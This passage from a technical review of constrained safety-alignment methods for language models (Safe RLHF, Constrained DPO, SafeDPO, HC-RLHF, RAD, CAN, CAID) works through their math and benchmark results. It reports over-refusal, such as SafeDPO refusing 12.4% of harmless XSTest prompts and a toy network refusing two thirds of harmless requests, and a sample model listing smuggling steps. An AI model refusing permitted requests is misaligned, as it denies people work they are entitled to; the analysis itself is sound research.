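$$\frac{16.70}{\sqrt{10{,}000}}\approx 0.17.$$

If the five responses to each prompt always had the same cost, there would really be only 2,000 observations, and the standard error would be

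$$\frac{16.70}{\sqrt{2{,}000}}\approx 0.37.$$

The measured average is therefore between 1.6 and 3.5 standard errors below the limit. If the true average were exactly 0, a result at least this low would occur about 6% of the time with fully correlated responses and about 0.03% with independent ones. The model probably meets the limit on prompts like these, as measured by the Beaver cost model. The answer would be firmer if the paper had reported the correlation between responses to the same prompt.

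Choosing the best of 15 saved policies does not bias this test, because the selection used training prompts and the test used different ones. However, the standard error covers only this one trained model, and another run could settle at a slightly different λ. Between the models in the table, the average cost changes by 15 to 33 points per unit of λ, so lowering λ by 0.02 to 0.04 would eliminate the 0.58 margin.

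The experiment shows only that one model's measured average was slightly below the limit, which is a weaker result than the safety guarantee described in the paper's abstract.

### Unsafe answers under a safe average

An average cost below the limit does not show how many responses are unsafe, because very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Liu and colleagues do not report that share, but it can be roughly estimated from the averages and standard deviations. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 49% of the λ = 0.4 model's responses would have a positive cost, which counts as unsafe under the cost model, compared with about 22% for λ = 1 and 13% for Beaver-v1. Real costs may be skewed, so these percentages could be well off, but the paper's scatter plots also show more harmful responses at λ = 0.4 than at λ = 1.

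*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), reports that before safety training, their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model had an average cost of about 0, yet only 55% of its responses had costs on the safe side of zero. They trained the cost model only on comparisons, which leaves its zero point arbitrary, so people would not necessarily call the other 45% unsafe. But wherever zero lies, the average cost can meet a limit while nearly half of the responses exceed it.

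Lowering λ from 1 to 0.4 raises the average reward by 1.36 points and, by the rough estimate above, more than doubles the share of unsafe responses.

Liu and colleagues print sample answers that show the difference. Asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model lists steps for doing it, while the λ = 1 model mostly explains how to import goods legally with the right permits. Beaver-v1 also lists steps for smuggling, though it has the lowest average cost of the five models.

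The simplest remedy is to lower the limit on average cost. A developer who set it at −9.5 would get roughly the λ = 1 model, with fewer unsafe responses and less reward. But the right limit is hard to choose in advance, because the share of unsafe responses depends on the whole distribution of costs, not just the average. Several later methods therefore change the constraint itself.

### A rule for every response

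SafeDPO requires every response to have a cost of at most zero, the constraint that Dai and colleagues had found too hard to guarantee. It treats the reward of an unsafe response as minus infinity, so the best policy gives unsafe responses zero probability and shifts the reference model toward safe responses with high reward. SafeDPO needs no search for λ, because no amount of reward can compensate for an unsafe response.

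The method swaps the labels when only the less helpful response in a pair is safe, and it discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. An optional margin in the DPO loss pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart.

Hard labels are much less of a problem in SafeDPO than in Constrained DPO, because SafeDPO's theory requires an infinite gap between a safe response and an unsafe one. In the two-response example from the background section, the correct SafeDPO solution is to always choose the safe answer, B. Constrained DPO with hard labels ends up with the same policy by accident.

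However, because SafeDPO discards pairs, it learns nothing from a prompt whose stored answers are all unsafe. Whether the model refuses that prompt then depends on what it learned elsewhere. The proof also assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt, which is usually reasonable because a refusal is nearly always possible.

The stricter rule produced a more cautious model. On XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 that are actually unsafe, the results were as follows:

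| Model | Refusals of harmless prompts | Safe responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO avoided all 31 of the unsafe answers that Safe RLHF gave, but it fully or partly refused 31 harmless requests, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the application. SafeDPO can still give unsafe answers, because a trained network only approximates the ideal policy. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the Beaver cost model classified about 3% of SafeDPO's responses as unsafe.

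### Confidence in the average

High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the limit on the average cost and adds a statistical test. The developer sets some prompts aside, then trains the policy under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the limit. After training, the developer measures costs on the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound for the average. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

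At a 90% confidence level, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model that breaks the limit, provided that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. The second condition is more likely to fail, because people who want harmful answers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

The λ = 0.4 Constrained DPO model passes the same test at 90% confidence, whether its responses are independent (upper bound −0.37) or responses to the same prompt are fully correlated (−0.10). It narrowly fails at 95% confidence with full correlation, where the bound is 0.03. A developer who wanted more certainty could set the limit about a point lower during training.

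The evidence for HC-RLHF fits the theory but is limited. In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, the method never returned a model that broke the limit, but a method with a true failure rate of 10% would still have a 4% chance of doing the same. With Llama-3.2-3B, in one run at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

The guarantee still covers only the average cost, so a model can satisfy it while giving some unsafe responses if safe ones offset them. Constrained DPO's cost model learned only from comparisons, so a cost limit of 0 has no particular connection to what annotators would call safe.

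### Limits on the distribution of costs

Chittepu and colleagues propose Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. Ideally, the trained policy would have a lower cost at every percentile, so that its worst 1% of responses is less harmful than the reference model's worst 1%, and so on down to the safest. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is a demanding condition, so RAD trains with a looser one:

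$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\!\big(0,\;Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile, and κ is the required improvement. A developer who cares most about severe harm can put all the weight on the highest costs. For example, spreading the weight evenly over the worst 5% of responses constrains conditional value-at-risk, the measure that Zheng and Liu plan to use in their later project.

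With equal weights, though, the looser condition is weaker than a limit on the average. Any policy that lowers the average cost by 10 points meets a target of κ = 10, but so does a policy that lowers the cost of its safer half by 20 points, even if its most harmful responses get worse. This is because the maximum in the formula leaves out any quantile where the policy has become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues report that quantiles which get worse typically disappear as training converges, but the constraint does not require this. Putting the weight on the highest costs prevents a policy from meeting the target by improving only its safer responses.

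The experiments also support giving more weight to the worst responses. Chittepu and colleagues compared RAD with Safe RLHF on Qwen2.5-3B, using three random seeds and a cost limit of −10. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe. For RAD, the figure was 97% with conditional value-at-risk, 92% with equal weights, and 88% when it targeted a single quantile.

The conditional value-at-risk version earned less reward than Safe RLHF in most direct comparisons. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged this version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Those rates varied by 7 to 8 percentage points between seeds, so the advantage could easily be noise.

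## CAN: finding the multiplier from reference-model samples

Constrained DPO must train a new policy each time it changes λ, because it measures average cost on that policy's own responses. In May 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed estimating the same average from the reference model's responses instead. Their method, CAN (Constrained Alignment via dualization), solves for λ before any training and then trains the policy once.

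### The dual function without the trained policy

The dual function from the background section contains the partition function Z_λ(x), which adds up π_ref(y|x) exp((r − λc)/β) over every possible response. A sum weighted by the reference model's probabilities is an average over the reference model's responses. The dual function is therefore

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]+\lambda\,C_{\mathrm{limit}}.$$

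The trained policy no longer appears in the formula. To estimate g, a developer generates several responses to each prompt with the reference model, scores them, averages the exponentiated combined scores for each prompt, takes the logarithm of each average, and averages the logarithms over prompts.

Differentiating with respect to λ brings down a factor of −c/β inside the inner average, and the β in front cancels the one in the denominator:

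$$\frac{dg}{d\lambda}=C_{\mathrm{limit}}-\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[c\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}\big]}\right].$$

The fraction is an average cost in which each reference response has the weight exp((r − λc)/β). The best policy for λ tilts the reference model by exactly these weights, so the fraction equals that policy's average cost. With n sampled responses to a prompt, the estimate is

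$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{(r_i-\lambda c_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{(r_j-\lambda c_j)/\beta}}.$$

Changing λ changes only the weights, so the whole search for λ is arithmetic on stored scores.

In the two-response example, suppose the reference model generates 50 copies of A and 50 of B. At λ = 0.449, each A has a weight of e^0.20 = 1.23 and each B has a weight of e^0.90 = 2.45. A then has one third of the total weight, and the weighted average cost is 4/3 − 4/3 = 0. The slope is zero, so 0.449 is the right λ, and finding it didn't require training a policy.

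Real samples rarely split evenly. With 40 copies of A and 60 of B, the same calculation gives λ = 0.381, and the best policy for that λ has a true average cost of 0.57, which is over the limit. With 60 copies of A, λ is 0.516 and the true average cost is −0.5.

### Solve for λ, then train once

Huang and colleagues work with a safety score, which is the cost with its sign reversed, and require the trained policy to be safer than the reference model by a margin b. In terms of cost, the constraint is

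$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]-b.$$

The reference model that Liu and colleagues used had an average cost of 10.63 on test prompts, so their limit of 0 corresponds to a margin of 10.63.

A margin avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero point. If a cost model gives every response to some prompt 5 extra points, both sides of the constraint rise equally. But a margin only describes an improvement, so a model that is 3 points safer than a very harmful one may still be very harmful.

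MoCAN, the version of CAN for developers who have reward and cost models, works as follows:

1. Generate responses to a set of prompts with the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes the estimated dual function.
3. Relabel pairs of responses according to r − λc and train the policy on them with DPO.

The pairs in the last step can come from the reference model or from an existing dataset. MoCAN samples their labels, as the theory requires, while Constrained DPO uses hard labels. Sampling helps little when the combined gaps are large or the labels stay fixed over several passes through the data, for the reasons given in the discussion of label repairs.

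Because CAN fixes λ before training starts, it also avoids the interaction between a changing policy and a changing multiplier. Huang and colleagues point out that methods that update the two in turn do not necessarily converge, even though the constrained problem is convex. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still describes designing such updates so that the final policy provably converges as an open problem.

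### Why solving for λ is easy

The second derivative of the dual function g is the within-prompt variance of cost from the earlier formula, divided by β. A variance cannot be negative, so g is convex, and any point where its slope is zero is a minimum.

Huang and colleagues also prove that g is smooth, meaning that its second derivative never exceeds some fixed number, so small enough downhill steps always reduce g. They give the bound as G/β, where G is the largest magnitude of the safety score, but their own variance formula gives G²/β, because a quantity between −G and G can have a variance of up to G². If scores reach 20 and β is 0.1, the bound rises from 200 to 4,000, and the guaranteed safe step size falls from 0.005 to 0.00025.

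Under the assumptions of the paper's convergence result, the second derivative also stays above some positive number near the right λ. This property, called local strong convexity, makes the right λ unique and the final convergence fast.

With a single cost limit, a developer can find λ by bisection, which needs no step size. The estimated average cost can only fall as λ rises, so one can test the midpoint of an interval, discard the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeat. Ten tests narrow an interval from 0 to 2 to a width of about 0.002. Gradient steps become useful when there are several limits, a case the theory covers but the experiments do not.

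### When a few responses carry all the weight

Estimating g accurately is the difficult part. The weights depend exponentially on scores divided by β, and Huang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for MoCAN. A response whose combined score is 1 point higher than another's therefore gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight.

If four sampled responses have combined scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, then with β = 1 the highest-scoring response has 64% of the weight, and the estimate is about as precise as an unweighted average of two responses. With β = 0.1, the highest-scoring response has more than 99.99% of the weight. At this β, when the top scores differ by more than a few tenths of a point, the estimated policy comes close to picking the response with the highest combined score from each prompt's sample.

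The estimate gives no weight to a response missing from the sample, even if it scores well. Suppose the reference model gives some response with probability 1 in 1,000, and its combined score is 2 points above every other response's. With β = 0.1, the best policy would give this response almost every time, because its weight is about 485,000 times that of all the others combined. But a set of 128 samples misses it 88% of the time. When that happens, the estimated average cost and λ are both far too low if the response is harmful, and the estimated cost is too high if the response is safe.

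Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They found that λ stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large margins, but was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially when the margin was large. This is expected, because the safest of 20 responses is usually less safe than the safest of 128, and a larger λ is then needed to reach the same average cost. If the margin exceeds what even the safest sampled responses provide, the estimated problem has no solution, although a trained policy might meet the margin.

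Adding prompts does not correct this error, because it arises separately within each prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers to worry more about the number of responses per prompt than about the number of prompts. Their estimates probably had not fully converged even at 128 responses per prompt. At β = 0.1, the exact policy can make a response thousands of times as likely as the reference model does, but reweighting a sample of 128 can raise a response's share by a factor of at most 128.

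The text generation settings may make rare responses even harder to find. They include a top-p value of 0.9, which at each step excludes the least likely tokens, which together make up the last 10% of the probability. If Huang and colleagues used this setting for the stored responses, they sampled from a narrower distribution than the one in the formula.

CAN therefore needs no rollouts of the trained policy, but it does not necessarily generate less text. Its 128,000 reference responses are more than twice the 60,000 responses that Constrained DPO generated over 15 rounds. However, the developer generates the reference responses only once and can reuse their scores for any other margin or value of β.

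The same weights determine how much errors in the scoring models matter. Huang and colleagues prove that if the cost model is accurate to within ε on differences between pairs of reference responses, the trained policy misses its margin by at most

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac12}+\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}\right)\varepsilon,$$

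where π̂ is the best policy according to the learned scores and the average also runs over prompts. If π̂ puts all its probability on responses that the reference model gives 1 time in 128, raising each by the same factor, the multiplier in front of ε is 8.7. An error of 1 point could then cost up to 8.7 points of safety. This is a worst case, but it shows why accuracy on typical reference responses is not enough when training favors rare ones.

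A similar bound on the loss of reward assumes that the truly best policy also meets the limit according to the learned cost model. Du and colleagues object that this is hard to verify. The assumption is also delicate, because the best policy's average cost is normally exactly at the limit, so even a slight overestimate by the cost model would make it false.

### Predicted and measured safety

To test the predictions, Huang and colleagues trained eight MoCAN models, starting from the same reproduction of Alpaca-7B as Safe RLHF. They used the version 1.0 Beaver reward and cost models and about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the reduction in average cost relative to the reference model, both as predicted from the stored responses and as measured on two new responses to each test prompt.

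| λ | Predicted reduction | Measured reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The predictions agree well with the results, and none is more than about 0.4 points from the middle of its interval. At λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, the models were safer than predicted. At λ = 2, the prediction is at the top of its interval, so that model probably fell slightly short of its margin. The other five predictions lie inside their intervals.

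The method works surprisingly well, given how unreliable the weights should be at β = 0.1. This may be because two errors roughly cancel. The prediction describes a policy that can only choose among 128 sampled responses, while the trained model is limited by LoRA and three passes through the data. Both probably stay much closer to the reference model than the exact best policy would. If so, the results support the method as a practical forecast for this setup, but they are weaker evidence that it has found the λ of the original problem. Repeating the test with 1,000 responses per prompt, or with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, would help show whether the errors cancel.

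The right λ also depends heavily on the setup. With the same β and scoring models, MoCAN with λ = 0.35 reduced average cost by less than 1 point, whereas Constrained DPO with λ = 0.4 reduced it by 11.21 points. The reference models, prompts and labels were different, so a developer cannot assume that a λ from one project will work in another.

CAN calculates λ before training, on the assumption that stage two will reach the exact best policy. If training instead produces a model with an average cost of 2 when the limit is 0, CAN does not adjust λ, whereas Constrained DPO would measure the excess and raise λ for the next round. Anyone using CAN should therefore test the finished model on new prompts, as Huang and colleagues did, and be prepared to train again with a larger margin. The λ from stage one could also serve as the starting value for Constrained DPO, which might then need only two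 or three rounds.

CAN saves considerable compute when one training run is enough. Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours per model on one 48 GB A6000 GPU. Their three passes covered about 73,000 pairs, compared with up to 48,000 in a round of Constrained DPO. If training took most of the 15 hours, a full round of Constrained DPO would take about 10 hours on the same GPU, and 15 rounds would take about 150. Huang and colleagues themselves claim a saving of at least 25%, compared with the 20 hours that another constrained RLHF project reported on a faster GPU.

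They also had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model with the reference model. For any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest of the methods they tested, which included Beaver-v1 and DPO but not Constrained DPO. However, the safety verdicts also partly reflect helpfulness, because the judge was instructed first to evaluate "helpfulness and quality" and later to favor responses that add helpful information once they are safe.

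### PeCAN: scores from aligned models

PeCAN is for developers who have preference labels but no reward or cost model. They first train one model with DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the safety labels. As the background section explained, a DPO-trained model contains its own reward, up to a shift for each prompt. PeCAN therefore replaces the combined score with

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{help}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

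The second logarithm has a plus sign because responses that the safety-trained model favors have a low cost. The rest of the procedure is the same as in MoCAN. The unknown shifts can be ignored because they cancel within each pair and in the margin constraint, but a fixed cost limit would require knowing them.

PeCAN takes three DPO runs if the developer starts from scratch. A developer who already has suitable aligned models can use them, even if they were trained with different KL coefficients, as long as those coefficients are known.

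Huang and colleagues found that PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN in the GPT-4 Turbo comparisons. They attribute this mainly to the log-probabilities of the two aligned models, which predicted human preferences less reliably than the Beaver scores did. A well-calibrated score that implies a 70% preference should agree with annotators about 70% of the time, and the Beaver models came closer to this overall. Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of the test of predicted safety because it does not use a cost model.

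### Later results

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) independently tested MoCAN, PeCAN and several other methods in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, running the official code on two newer models that had already received safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench that produced harmful answers (lower is better) and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

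| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 7.50 | 34.15 | 75.44 |
| with MoCAN | 6.83 | 36.45 | 74.98 |
| with PeCAN | 8.83 | 12.79 | 59.36 |
| with DPO on safety labels | 5.67 | 14.83 | 62.55 |
| with Safe RLHF | 41.34 | 44.77 | 51.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.83 | 41.88 | 81.65 |
| with MoCAN | 17.83 | 41.33 | 81.65 |
| with PeCAN | 18.48 | 45.42 | 82.87 |
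| with DPO on safety labels | 18.33 | 40.91 | 80.67 |
| with Safe RLHF | 32.25 | 37.95 | 75.28 |

MoCAN preserved both models' general abilities but did little to make them safer. On Llama 3, PeCAN had a lower rate of harmful answers than MoCAN on six of the seven safety benchmarks, but it scored lower on all seven tests of general ability. On Qwen, MoCAN was safer than PeCAN on six of the seven safety benchmarks, sometimes only slightly. The ranking from the original experiments therefore does not hold for every base model.

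These results show little about whether the methods meet a cost limit, because Niu and colleagues measured harmful answers instead of average cost. How far a MoCAN model should move also depends on the margin. The training data may also have contributed, since other models wrote the stored responses and a newer model may rarely produce anything like them. As in most such comparisons, the researchers tested their own method against baselines they may have tuned less carefully. They did run every method three times, and the damage from Safe RLHF is far too large to be noise.

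*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the same closed-form dual, the log-of-an-average formula, during text generation instead of training, with a separate λ for each new token. Repeated gradient steps would be too slow there, so the method approximates the dual function by a parabola around λ = 0 and uses the parabola's minimum. This approximation can be inaccurate. In the two-response example, it gives λ = 0.87 instead of 0.449, and the policy's average cost falls to −1.77 when 0 would have been enough. Still, the method beat the best earlier multi-objective decoding method by 22.3% in GPT-4's helpfulness comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF while meeting its harmlessness threshold.

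Three of CAN's developers, Li, Bastani and Ding, went back to updating λ repeatedly during training. In 2025, they argued with Zhang and colleagues that methods that compute λ only once do not reach the optimum among the policies a language model's parameters can represent.

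## CAID: repeated updates when the model cannot represent the ideal policy

A real network can represent only some of the possible distributions over responses, so the λ that suits the ideal policy can leave the trained policy's cost above or below the limit. To address this mismatch, Zhang and colleagues' CAID (Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization) updates λ after each round of training, as Constrained DPO does.

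### A harmless prompt the network cannot recognize

Adding a second prompt to the two-response example shows how the mismatch arises. Response A answers the request and response B refuses it. The first prompt is harmful and keeps its old rewards and costs. The second is harmless, and answering it has reward 2, refusing it has reward 0, and both have cost 0. The two prompts are equally common, the reference model answers each with probability 1/2, β is 1 and the cost limit is 0.

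Now suppose the network cannot tell the prompts apart, so it must answer both with the same probability.

| Policy | λ | Answers harmful prompt | Answers harmless prompt | Average cost | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.449 | 33% | 88% | 0 | 1.02 |
| Network | 0.449 | 66% | 66% | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Network | 0.898 | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.61 |

The harmless prompt has no effect on the ideal λ, because its two responses have the same cost. CAN would return λ = 0.449 for any network. At that value this network breaks the limit, because the harmless prompt makes it more likely to answer in general.

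Measuring the trained policy corrects this. With a step size of 0.4, λ goes from 0.449 to 0.838, then 0.887 and 0.896, close to the 0.898 required for this network. The correction also makes the network refuse two thirds of harmless requests, which no choice of λ can prevent while the network treats the two prompts alike.

λ can also be too high. If refusing the second prompt were more helpful by 2 points, the network would have an average cost of −0.38 at λ = 0.449. This is safer than the limit requires, so λ should fall to 0.231.

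### The algorithm

Each round follows the same cycle as Constrained DPO: relabel the pairs for the current λ, train the policy on them with DPO, measure the average cost of the policy's own responses, and update λ. The main practical difference is that Zhang and colleagues use sampled labels, while Liu and colleagues used hard ones. Zhang and colleagues also keep λ from falling below zero and, as in CAN, set the limit as a safety margin b over the reference model.

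The two papers differ more in what they prove. Liu and colleagues analyzed the best policy over all distributions. Zhang and colleagues analyze a version of CAID in which each round finds the best policy the network can represent, and they ask how far the result can be from the true constrained optimum.

### Duality among the policies a network can reach

Let θ stand for the network's weights. The parameterized dual function is the best value of the Lagrangian that any choice of weights can achieve:

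$$g_\Theta(\lambda)=\max_{\theta}\,J(\pi_\theta,\lambda).$$

For fixed weights, J is a straight line in λ. The maximum of straight lines is convex, so g_Θ is convex even though J is not concave in the weights. Searching for λ therefore remains an easy one-dimensional problem, but finding the best weights at each λ is hard.

The rewritten objective from the background section gives the exact distance between the two dual functions:

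$$g(\lambda)-g_\Theta(\lambda)=\beta\,\min_{\theta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*_\lambda).$$

This difference, the parameterization gap, is zero if the network can represent the ideal policy for λ. Otherwise, it measures how close the network can get. The constant ε is an upper bound on the gap over the relevant range of λ.

Write P* for the value of the constrained problem over all distributions and D_Θ* for the lowest point of g_Θ, which lies at λ_Θ. Strong duality makes P* the lowest point of g. Since g_Θ is never above g and never more than ε below it, their lowest points satisfy

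$$0\;\le\;P^*-D_\Theta^*\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

This is a compact form of the first main result of Zhang and colleagues, which bounds the primal-dual gap between the constrained optimum over distributions and the dual optimum over weights. In the example with two prompts, P* is 1.02 and D_Θ* is 0.61. The difference, 0.41, is less than the parameterization gap at λ_Θ, which is 0.67.

The argument does not depend on DPO. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to translate questions into database queries, alternates λ updates with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its theorem has the same form, with a primal-dual gap that depends mainly on how well the network covers the space of policies and disappears if the coverage is perfect.

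A small primal-dual gap does not guarantee that the network has a good policy within the limit. If the network in the original one-prompt example can only always choose A or always choose B, the parameterized dual function has a sharp corner at λ = 1/3, where its value is −0.03. The only reachable policy that meets the limit always chooses B and has a value of −0.69, so strong duality fails over this network's weights even though it holds over distributions. The updates keep moving λ back and forth across the corner, as they did with hard labels.

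### How far reward and cost can miss

Zhang and colleagues also bound the reward loss and constraint violation of the policies trained at or near the best λ, because the dual value is not itself a policy's reward. A version of these bounds follows from the same quantities in a few steps.

Start with λ. Suppose g is strongly convex, meaning here that its second derivative is at least μ between λ* (the ideal multiplier) and λ_Θ. Moving from λ* to λ_Θ then raises g by at least μ/2 times the squared distance. But g can be at most ε above its minimum at λ_Θ, so

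$$|\lambda_\Theta-\lambda^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}}.$$

Next, let all costs lie between −M and M, and let V be the average cost of the network's best policy at λ_Θ minus the limit. If λ* is positive, two errors contribute to V. The network's policy differs from the ideal policy for λ_Θ, and that policy differs from the ideal one for λ*. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much an average can change when the KL divergence is small, bounds the first error. The smoothness of g bounds the second. Together they give

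$$|V|\;\le\;M\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\beta}}+\frac{M^2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mu}}.$$

The difference in penalized reward between the constrained optimum and this policy is then at most

$$\varepsilon+\lambda_\Theta|V|.$$

If the network can represent the ideal policies exactly, ε and all three bounds are zero. This is what it means to say that dual methods find the constrained optimum up to a parameterization gap.

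The square roots make the bounds grow quickly for small ε. Suppose that costs lie between −20 and 20, β is 0.1, and the network can get within a KL divergence of 0.01 of each ideal policy, which makes ε 0.001. If costs have a variance of at least 28 within prompts, μ is 280. Although the network can nearly match each ideal policy, the bound on the violation is then about 13.5 points, which is of little use to a developer who wants a model 3 or 4 points safer.

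Repeated updates can do much better than this worst case. If λ_Θ is positive and g_Θ has no corner there, the slope of g_Θ at λ_Θ is zero, so the average cost of the network's best policy exactly equals the limit. The reward loss is then at most ε. At CAN's λ*, the network's average cost need not equal the limit, so a violation can remain no matter how accurately the developer estimates λ*. This is the strongest theoretical reason to measure the trained policy and update λ again.

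### Convergence with imperfect training

Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence result for rounds that do not find the best weights. It concerns the best iterate, so it guarantees that some round comes close to the optimum, but not that the last one does.

The standard argument for approximate subgradients shows what such a guarantee looks like. Let δ be the largest shortfall in J from imperfect training, G the largest gap between average cost and limit, and α the step size. After T rounds starting from λ₀, the lowest value of g_Θ among the multipliers tried exceeds the minimum by at most

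$$\frac{(\lambda_0-\lambda_\Theta)^2}{2\alpha T}+\frac{\alpha G^2}{2}+\delta.$$

The first term falls with more rounds and the second falls with smaller steps, but changing λ does not reduce δ. With 15 rounds, an initial error of 0.5 and cost gaps of up to 10, the best constant step size is about 0.013, and the bound is 1.29 + δ. A later round can produce a worse policy than an earlier one, so it makes sense to save every policy, as Constrained DPO does.

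*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* analyzes the last policy instead. Its method first predicts the next policy and the next λ, then uses these predictions in the updates. It uses the predicted policy only to evaluate the λ update, so the prediction requires no extra policy gradients. But the paper links its updates over distributions to weight updates only for a tabular softmax, which has a separate parameter for every response to every prompt. Such a model can match any ideal policy, so it has no parameterization gap. This link does not cover a language model with shared weights, and Du and colleagues likewise leave extending their own theory to parameterized policies for future work.

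### Which assumptions a developer can check

Slater's condition is the easiest to check because the developer needs only one policy whose average cost is below the limit by more than the sampling error. Training once with a large λ will often produce such a policy. If it does not, this network may be unable to meet the limit, even though some other distribution could.

The strong convexity of g can be partly measured. It depends on the within-prompt variance of cost under the ideal policy, and several responses per prompt are enough to estimate a variance of this kind. However, the developer can sample only from the reference model or a trained policy, and reweighting reference samples is unreliable when β is small. For the network itself, the developer can check directly by training at two nearby values of λ and comparing the average costs, but this takes a lot of compute. If the costs barely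 differ, a small error in the cost estimate can change λ a lot.

Bounded scores are plausible for a given cost model. Huang and colleagues plotted the Beaver safety scores of their reference responses, and the scores appeared bounded. But a sample cannot rule out an extreme score on unusual text.

The parameterization gap is the most difficult. *ConstrainedSQL* assumes that the weights can approximate every policy to within a fixed error. Taken literally, this includes policies that answer a question but refuse a trivial rewording of it, and no practical network can represent all of these. The bounds above require a much weaker assumption, because they involve only the ideal policies for a range of λ.

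Even for those policies, nobody can search all possible weights. But a developer can estimate the combined effect of a limited network and imperfect training, since for any trained policy

$$g(\lambda)-J(\pi_\theta,\lambda)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*_\lambda).$$

CAN's reference samples give an estimate of g(λ), and the trained policy's responses give its average reward, cost and KL penalty, which together give its Lagrangian. A large difference between g(λ) and the Lagrangian means that the policy is far from ideal. A small difference is weaker evidence that the policy is close to ideal, because the logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so CAN tends to underestimate g. With few samples, the estimated difference could be negative.

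### DPO may not find the best reachable policy

The theory requires each round to maximize J over the network's weights. DPO does this when the network can represent the ideal policy and there are enough correctly sampled labels. When the network cannot represent that policy, DPO generally produces a different policy from the one that maximizes J, because DPO fits preference probabilities on the stored pairs, while J depends on the responses the policy generates.

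In the example with two prompts, with equal numbers of pairs for each prompt, many sampled labels and β = 1, DPO makes the shared probability of answering equal to the average of the two ideal probabilities. At λ = 0.898, the ideal probabilities are 3% for the harmful prompt and 88% for the harmless one, so the DPO policy answers 46% of the time. The policy that maximizes J answers 33% of the time. The DPO policy's average cost is 0.37 instead of 0.

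Raising λ further does not solve this. The ideal probability of answering the harmful prompt cannot fall below zero, and the ideal probability for the harmless prompt stays at 88%, so DPO's policy always answers at least 44% of the time. Its average cost stays above 0.32, and λ rises forever, even though the network can represent a policy that meets the limit.

The convergence theorem still holds if δ includes this shortfall, but its guarantee is weaker because longer DPO training would not remove the error. PPO maximizes the Lagrangian more directly and does not have this bias, though it has its own training errors. The problem should be much smaller in a network that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones well than in this deliberately limited one. Developers can detect a serious case by checking whether the average cost stops falling as λ rises.

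### Repeated rounds on PKU-SafeRLHF

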